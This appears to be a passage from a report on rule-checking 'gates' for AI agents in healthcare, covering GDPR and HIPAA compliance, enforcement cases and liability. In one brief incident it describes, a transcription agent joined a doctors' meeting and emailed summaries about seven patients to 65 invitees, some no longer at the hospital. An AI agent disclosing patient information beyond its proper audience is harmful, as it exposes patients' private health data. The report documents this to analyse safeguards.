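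Suppose a European clinic sends coded kidney results to the company that hosts its agent's language model. A simple gate gives each item d one true-or-false label, personal(d). After the ruling, the label needs a second argument, personal(d, o), because the answer can depend on the organisation o. If the gate marks the results "not personal" because the host can't identify anyone, it may skip the check that the clinic has told its patients who receives their data. The clinic would then break the GDPR if it hadn't told them.

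The ruling also affects earlier conduct, because the Court's interpretations normally apply from the date a law took effect. In April 2023 a lower EU court had held that the regulator should have examined the data from Deloitte's point of view. A clinic that accurately encoded that judgment would have applied a wrong rule for more than two years, even if it kept a record of rule versions.

### Routes around the gate

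A gate can apply a correct, current rule and still miss violations. Data can be mislabeled, messages that are harmless individually can add up to a violation, and some data never pass through the gate.

Staff often bring in AI tools on their own. In a survey of 250 security and AI officials in health care, 72% said that AI tools or agents were in use without formal approval from the IT department (Bettelheim, 2026, *Health care's emerging risk*). The survey was done for Imprivata, a digital security company with an interest in the result. The 72% is the share of officials who reported unapproved use, so it doesn't show what share of tools lacked approval.

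Bettelheim also describes a 2024 case from Ontario. A transcription agent joined a meeting of hospital doctors through a recurring calendar invitation, transcribed what they said about seven patients, and emailed a summary to the 65 people on the invitation, some of whom had left the hospital. The agent did not have to bypass any access controls, because the doctors were speaking aloud.

The same thing can happen on a smaller scale. Suppose the metformin patient's doctor wants a second opinion on the agent's dose and types the kidney results, with the patient's name, into a chatbot on her own phone. If the chatbot company has no contract with the clinic, this is probably an impermissible disclosure under HIPAA, even though the gate logged no violation that day.

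Imprivata's chief medical officer, Sean Kelly, suggests giving agents credentials that work only for one task and a limited time. These would stop an unapproved agent from opening a patient's chart by itself, but they wouldn't stop a doctor from reading the chart and typing its contents into an unapproved chatbot. Offering staff an approved chatbot would probably do more to prevent that.

### Duties that no action can fulfil

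A clinic's compliance, C, has two parts:

C = (every action is lawful) AND O

where O is true if the clinic has met the duties that fall on the organisation, such as analysing risks, signing contracts and training staff. A gate can affect only the first part. If O is false, C is false whatever the agent does, and it stays false even if the gate blocks everything.

Better logic wouldn't help much here. DeYoung and colleagues did not encode sections that make abstract demands, such as GLBA's requirement for standards to keep customer records secure. No event in a log corresponds to having an adequate standard.

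HHS regularly penalises failures of this kind. Its Office for Civil Rights runs a Risk Analysis Initiative aimed at organisations that never properly assessed the risks to their electronic PHI. McDonald Hopkins' *OCR announces 11th and 12th Risk Analysis Initiative enforcement actions* reports 16 settlements involving this failure between January and August 2025. After a six-month gap, HHS (2026) announced the initiative's eleventh case in February, involving an addiction treatment centre.

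Four more settlements followed on 23 April 2026, all after ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock an organisation's data and demand payment. The settlements totalled over $1 million, for incidents affecting more than 427,000 people (LaMaster and Connelly, *Ransomware enforcement update*, 2026). Sidley's *Risk Analysis in the Crosshairs* (2026) reports that HHS found a missing or inadequate risk analysis in all four cases. The initiative's fourteenth case came in June, when a retailer's employee health plan agreed to pay $450,000 over a breach that may have affected 10,023 people (Nixon Peabody, *Health plan settlement marks OCR's 20th ransomware and 14th Risk Analysis Initiative*, 2026). In August the hospital group OSF Healthcare paid $552,250 after a ransomware breach (Jaeger, *OSF Healthcare pays $552,250 for HIPAA violations from ransomware breach*, 2026).

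The case of Lehigh Valley Health Network shows how little of such a penalty a gate might have prevented. Attackers broke into the systems of a physician group that the network had acquired, and posted clinical photographs of patients online when the network didn't pay. Fisher (2026), in *Ransomware Fallout*, lists five failures that HHS alleged in its October 2026 settlement. The second column considers a gate on an AI agent's actions:

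| Alleged failure | Could a gate have prevented it? |
|---|---|
| No risk analysis | No |
| No procedures for regularly reviewing system activity | No, although its log would have given staff something to review |
| Impermissible disclosure of PHI | No, because the attackers took the data without going through an agent |
| Late notice to patients | No, although software could have sent reminders |
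| Late notice to HHS | No, for the same reason |

The network discovered the attack in February 2023 and reported it on 15 May, at least 16 days after the 60-day limit. It paid HHS $800,000, having already settled a class action by patients for $65 million. A clinic that considers only the regulator's fines may therefore badly underestimate the cost of a failure.

Many of these cases began with an organisation's own report of a breach, and HHS can prove more easily that a document is missing than that a nurse had no need to open a chart. The cases therefore don't show that unlawful look-ups are rare or unimportant.

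Portugal's data protection authority fined the Barreiro Montijo hospital centre €400,000 in 2018, partly because too many people could open clinical records. The hospital had 985 active accounts with a doctor's access rights but only 296 doctors. A gate that checked whether the requester had the role of doctor would have passed every look-up from all 985 accounts. The fault lay in how the hospital created and closed accounts.

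The GDPR's fines give some support to checking individual actions. Arfelt and colleagues note that the articles they can monitor, on matters such as consent and erasure, are among those with the highest maximum fines, up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is larger. The maximum for a missing impact assessment is half that.

### How far better rules can go

A clinic that isn't sure exactly what the law allows can encode a stricter rule that stays safely within it. For example, if nobody can say which free-text notes an insurer needs, the gate can block all free text and send only a fixed list of fields. Olislaegers confirms that companies may restrict their own handling of data further than the law does.

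There is a limit to how strict the rule can be, because some disclosures are compulsory. Let M be the disclosures that the law requires, S those that the gate permits, and L those that the law permits. The clinic needs

M ⊆ S ⊆ L

For the insurer's summary, the gap between M and L is wide because HIPAA permits the disclosure but doesn't require it. There is hardly any gap when a patient asks for her own record. US rules against "information blocking" narrow the gap in other cases. A healthcare provider breaks these rules if it interferes with the exchange of electronic health information and knows that the interference is unreasonable. The exception for protecting privacy has conditions, so the clinic should record its reason for each stricter rule.

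Tamò-Larrieux and colleagues propose handling changes in the law with "softcoding", in which developers keep rules and thresholds separate from the program so that people can inspect, contest and change them. Softcoded rules can still be hard constraints, because a privacy officer can replace a rule that the agent can't override. But the clinic has to control who may edit the rules, since a rule that any manager can relax gives little protection.

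Lawyers can then approve each version before it takes effect. Their approval is worth more if they have judged concrete cases, such as the AI scribe's transcript, than if they have only read the formula. Even so, their approval wouldn't have protected a clinic from the ruling in *EDPS v SRB*, which corrected a lower court's reading of the law.

Software can also support human judgement without replacing it. In the design Olislaegers describes, a privacy officer writes a policy by choosing the data, purpose, recipient and legal ground from menus. If the officer chooses an uncertain ground such as "legitimate interest", the program shows a set of questions based on court cases and regulators' opinions. It then compares the finished policy with the encoded law and the company's other policies. The gate can apply the policy thousands of times after the officer has made the difficult decision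 with the relevant law on screen.

Default settings are the weak point. Olislaegers suggests ready-made policies for common types of business and notes that people usually keep the default. If a supplier sends 500 clinics a template that wrongly lists psychiatric history as necessary for drug approvals, most may adopt the mistake.

The most modest reply is that a gate is only one safeguard among several. Arfelt and colleagues would have people sample messages to see whether the contents are right, while software checks that every required message was sent. This division of labour makes sense, but the safeguards have to fail in different ways, because three programs that rely on the same purpose label will all miss the error when that label is false. None of these replies makes O true, so the clinic still has to do its risk analysis.

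### What credit does a clinic get for its gate?

In the United States, a January 2021 law requires HHS to consider an organisation's "recognised security practices" when it sets fines, concludes audits or agrees remedies for Security Rule violations. The organisation must show that it had the practices in place for at least the previous 12 months. Recognised practices include standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and a set of cybersecurity guidelines for the health sector.

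The law can reduce a penalty, but it doesn't give the clinic immunity. A gate could be part of a programme that follows the NIST standards, but it isn't a recognised practice on its own. Such a programme normally starts with a risk assessment, so a clinic that bought a gate and skipped the assessment would probably get little credit. A gate installed the week after a breach would be too late to reduce the penalty for that breach.

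Under Article 83 of the GDPR, authorities setting a fine must consider the technical measures an organisation had taken and whether it was negligent. In a December 2023 case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, the Court of Justice held that a breach doesn't by itself prove that security was inadequate, but that the organisation has to prove its measures were appropriate. A gate's log and approved rule versions would help it do so. Formal certification can also help, although under Article 42 it doesn't reduce the organisation's responsibility.

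### Who is liable when the encoded rule is wrong?

The clinic is usually liable for a violation that the system's checks miss, because HIPAA's duties fall on the covered entity and buying software doesn't transfer them. Penalties rise with the degree of fault, but HHS can't impose a penalty if the violation wasn't due to wilful neglect and the clinic corrected it within 30 days of when it knew, or should have known, about it. A clinic that never reviews its rules may therefore lose this defence before it notices the error.

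The gate's supplier is directly liable under HIPAA only if it is a business associate. If the supplier sells a program that the clinic runs on its own computers, and never handles PHI itself, the clinic's remedy depends on their contract. Suppliers often limit their liability in such contracts, so the clinic should settle who pays if a rule is wrong before it signs.

Under Article 82 of the GDPR, a patient who suffers harm can claim compensation from the clinic unless the clinic proves that it was in no way responsible. In December 2023, in a case about a Lithuanian Covid app, the Court of Justice held that an authority can fine an organisation for what its supplier did on its behalf, but only if the authority shows intent or negligence. A clinic would have a fairly good defence if its lawyers had approved an interpretation that a court then endorsed, but not if it had accepted the supplier's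 default without reading it.

A gate can also injure someone by blocking too much. A new EU directive on product liability treats software as a product, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. Under the directive, people who are physically or psychologically injured by a defective product placed on the market after that date can claim compensation without proving negligence. If a faulty rule hid a patient's allergy and she was injured as a result, she might have a claim against the gate's manufacturer, even if the rule had fully protected her privacy.
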